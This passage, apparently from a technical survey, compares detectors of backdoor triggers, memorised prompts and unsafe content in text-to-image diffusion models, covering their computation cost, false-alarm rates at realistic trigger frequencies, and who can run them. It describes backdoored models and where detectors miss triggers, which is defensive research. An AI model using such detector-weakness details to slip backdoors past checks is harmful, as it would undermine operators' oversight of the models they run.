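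This also helps explain why the best step differs between detectors. NaviT2I worked best at step 1, where it measures only the direct effect of the text. A detector of visible content has to wait until some sign of the picture appears. A backdoor that plants a pornographic image might set off both kinds of detector, but none of the groups that built these four detectors tested a backdoored model, so high scores on disguised prompts are not evidence that the detectors can find triggers.

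## What does early screening cost, and how often is it wrong?

The extra computation an early check requires depends on how many times it runs the denoising network and whether generating the image requires those runs anyway. NaviT2I, the detector that masks one word at a time, needs one pass for the full prompt and one for each content word. An average MS-COCO caption has about six content words, so it needs about seven passes.

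Zhai and colleagues timed three backdoor detectors on an RTX 3090 graphics card. NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per caption, T2IShield 7.4 and UFID 33. Each NaviT2I pass took about 0.18 seconds and each T2IShield denoising step about 0.15, so counting passes slightly understates NaviT2I's running time. Stable Diffusion limits prompts to 77 tokens, so even a prompt made up entirely of content words would need at most 76 passes. That is more than the 50 evaluations in a 50-step run without guidance, but fewer than the 100 in a run with it.

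### All the detectors on one scale

The table counts one network evaluation per denoising step. Guidance doubles the count for detectors that follow the normal run, but not for NaviT2I's masked prompts. The third column gives the evaluations beyond those needed to generate the image.

| Detector | Evaluations before a decision | Extra evaluations | Published time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NaviT2I | 7 | 6 to 7 | 1.24 s |
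| T2IShield | 50 | 0 | 7.4 s |
| UFID | 200 | 150 to 200 | 33 s |
| DAA-S | 6 | 0 | – |
| TNC-Detect | 8.3 on average, up to 30 | 0 | – |
| SET | 30 (calculated) | 25 (calculated) | – |
| Noise difference, first step | 2 | 0 with guidance, 1 without | 0.2 s |
| IGD | 5 | 0 | – |
| Wukong | 10 | 0 | 1.9 s |
| FlowGuard | 20 | 0 | – |

The times for the noise difference and Wukong come from other graphics cards, so only the first three are directly comparable.

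Li, Li and colleagues don't publish a running time for SET, but we can count its evaluations from its settings. SET records five steps of a normal run, then repeats them with each of five scaling factors, for a total of 5 + 5 × 5 = 30 evaluations. The normal run already includes the first five, so SET adds 25.

Wang, Gu and colleagues report an average of 8.3 steps for TNC-Detect, which probably covers only the prompts it flags. TNC-Detect can't clear a prompt until it has checked all 30 monitored steps, so the average would be at least 15 if it included the clean half of the test prompts.

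### Checks that reuse the image's own computation

Zhai and colleagues' timings make T2IShield look slow because they include the whole denoising run. If the prompt is clean, the user wanted that image anyway, so the check adds very little time. Its real disadvantage is that it can't stop a bad prompt until the run is over.

NaviT2I has the opposite problem. The full-prompt pass can double as the first denoising step if both use the same starting noise, but the masked passes don't help make the image. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, NaviT2I runs about 7,000 passes to avoid one run of 50 or 100 evaluations. It doesn't save computation overall, though it might still be worth using for security.

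Wukong checks for unsafe content at step 10, so it can stop a run early. Liu and colleagues measured 0.124 seconds for its classifier, slightly less than one denoising step. The check adds less than 2 per cent to a normal run, while stopping a run saves about three quarters of its time. Wukong saves time overall once it stops more than about 2 per cent of requests. It would save more if it let an operator drop an image filter.

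The noise difference can reveal memorised prompts, and it is the check that needs the least extra computation when guidance is on, because the sampler has already computed both predictions. Wen and colleagues also point out that services such as Midjourney typically generate four images per prompt. The check can then use four starting noises without extra evaluations, which makes it much more accurate than with one.

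Some detectors also need a one-off set-up. SET needs 1,000 clean prompts, or 30,000 evaluations by the count above. TNC-Detect needs 500 clean prompts for each guidance weight the service offers. Both set-ups take little computation for a service that makes millions of images, but the operator has to repeat them whenever it changes the model.

### When the whole run has only four steps

NaviT2I doesn't need fewer evaluations when the image takes fewer steps to generate. The table shows extra evaluations as a share of the run and counts all of NaviT2I's passes as extra.

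| Check | 50 steps, no guidance | 50 steps, with guidance | 4 steps, no guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NaviT2I, six content words | 14% | 7% | 175% |
| NaviT2I, nine content words | 20% | 10% | 250% |
| SET | 50% | 25% | Needs at least 5 steps |
| Noise difference, first step | 2% | 0% | 25% |

On a four-step model, generating the image takes fewer evaluations than checking the prompt with NaviT2I, so an operator could finish the image and inspect it with less computation. However, an ordinary image filter wouldn't detect a backdoor that turns a cat into a zebra. Running the masked prompts in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

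Detectors that track a run from step to step have a different problem, because a four-step run gives them very little data. TNC-Detect, for example, could compare only three pairs of neighbouring predictions. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested it with 20 to 500 steps, and its AUROC was slightly higher with 20 (98.3) than with 50 (96.7). That is encouraging for moderately short runs, but it may not hold for four-step runs, where each step covers a much wider range of noise levels.

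### How many flags would be right?

If clean scores follow a normal distribution, 11.5 per cent of clean prompts exceed NaviT2I's threshold of 1.2 standard deviations above the clean average.

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger and the detector catches all of them. Out of 1,000 prompts, it flags the triggered one and

0.115 × 999 ≈ 115

clean ones, so about 1 flag in 116 is right. A service with a million prompts a day would have about 115,000 false alarms. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If the model has no backdoor, every flag is false.

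Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that a false-alarm rate of 11.5 per cent is realistic. On four of their backdoors, NaviT2I had an AUROC of at least 99.8 but an accuracy of only 91.2 to 98.9 per cent. If it caught every triggered prompt in those tests, it must have flagged between 2.2 and 17.6 per cent of the clean prompts, or 11.3 per cent on average across the four.

### A stricter threshold misses more triggers

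Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lets more triggered prompts through. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Assume that clean and triggered scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. With Φ(x) as the share of a standard normal distribution below x,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

share of triggers caught = Φ(d − m)

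where m is the number of standard deviations between the clean average and the threshold. NaviT2I's AUROC of 97.0 on the one-token version of BadT2I gives d = 2.66, and its 85.5 on EvilEdit gives d = 1.50. The last two columns again assume 1 triggered prompt in 1,000.

| Threshold m | Clean prompts flagged | BadT2I triggers caught | EvilEdit triggers caught | Correct flags, BadT2I | Correct flags, EvilEdit |
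| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 93% | 62% | 1 in 125 | 1 in 187 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 75% | 31% | 1 in 31 | 1 in 75 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 37% | 7% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 21 |

At m = 1.2, the model predicts an accuracy of 90.6 per cent on BadT2I and 75.1 per cent on EvilEdit. Zhai and colleagues measured 91.4 and 71.7 per cent, so the model is roughly right at that threshold. Its predictions at m = 3 are less reliable because they depend on extreme scores, where real data often don't follow a normal distribution.

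In Wen and colleagues' tests, with the false-alarm rate held at 1 per cent, the noise difference caught 76.0 per cent of memorised prompts after one step and 94.4 per cent after ten. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were memorised, about 1 flag in 14 would be right after one step and 1 in 12 after ten. Waiting therefore greatly reduces the number of missed prompts but makes a flag only slightly more likely to be right.

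Instead of refusing a flagged prompt, an operator could restart the generation with a correction, as Wen and colleagues suggest. This would make a false alarm much less annoying for the user. The operator could also send flagged prompts to a slower second check, though this helps only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes.

### Why balanced tests hide the problem

Most of the backdoor tests use equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. With 500 of each, a detector that catches every trigger and flags 11.5 per cent of clean prompts makes about 58 false alarms and 500 correct flags, so 90 per cent of its flags are right. At the same threshold, less than 1 per cent of its flags are right when only 1 in 1,000 prompts is triggered. AUROC doesn't measure this drop because it doesn't depend on how common triggers are.

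The same thing happens with unsafe images. On Stable Diffusion 3, 91.7 per cent of the images that FlowGuard flagged at step 20 were unsafe, but so were about half of all the images in that test. Yang and colleagues' results imply that FlowGuard flagged about 8 per cent of the safe images. If only 1 image in 100 were unsafe, about 1 in 10 flagged images would actually be unsafe.

For half of all flags to be right, the false-alarm rate can't be higher than the share of bad prompts, which is 0.1 per cent in the backdoor example. A test with 500 clean prompts is too small to confirm such a low rate, because a detector that raises no false alarms in that test could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

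### Who could run these checks?

NaviT2I, T2IShield, DAA, SET and Wukong all need access to the model's internals, and SET also has to change the attention calculation. The company that runs the model could use any of these methods, as could anyone who downloads an open model such as Stable Diffusion, but a customer who only sends prompts to a commercial service could not.

Three of the other checks need only values that the sampler already handles. The noise difference and Yang and colleagues' IGD use predicted noise, and FlowGuard uses the latent. An operator can record these values without modifying the network, but commercial services don't normally give them to users.

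TNC-Detect is the only one designed for an outside auditor, who would work from logs that the company agrees to supply. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a company might refuse, because the logs could help someone copy the model. They suggest analysing encrypted logs inside secure hardware that releases only the result, but they haven't built or tested this. The auditor would also have to trust that the logs are genuine and come from the model that customers use.

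UFID needs only finished images, so an ordinary customer could run it, though at a higher cost than any of the other detectors.

### Is anyone using them?

None of the papers on these detectors documents an image service that used its check in 2025 or 2026. Wang, Gu and colleagues name OpenClaw and OpenRouter as platforms that could act as auditors, but only in a proposed scenario. Liu and colleagues mention that Google's Imagen, as used in Gemini, stops generation or withholds the image when it detects unsafe content. They give no evidence that the detection happens during denoising, and a filter on the prompt or the finished image would fit the same description.

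Some services may still use such a check, since a company could add one to its own system without announcing it. Liu's, Wen's and Wang's groups have all released their code, so an operator with access to a suitable model could try their methods.
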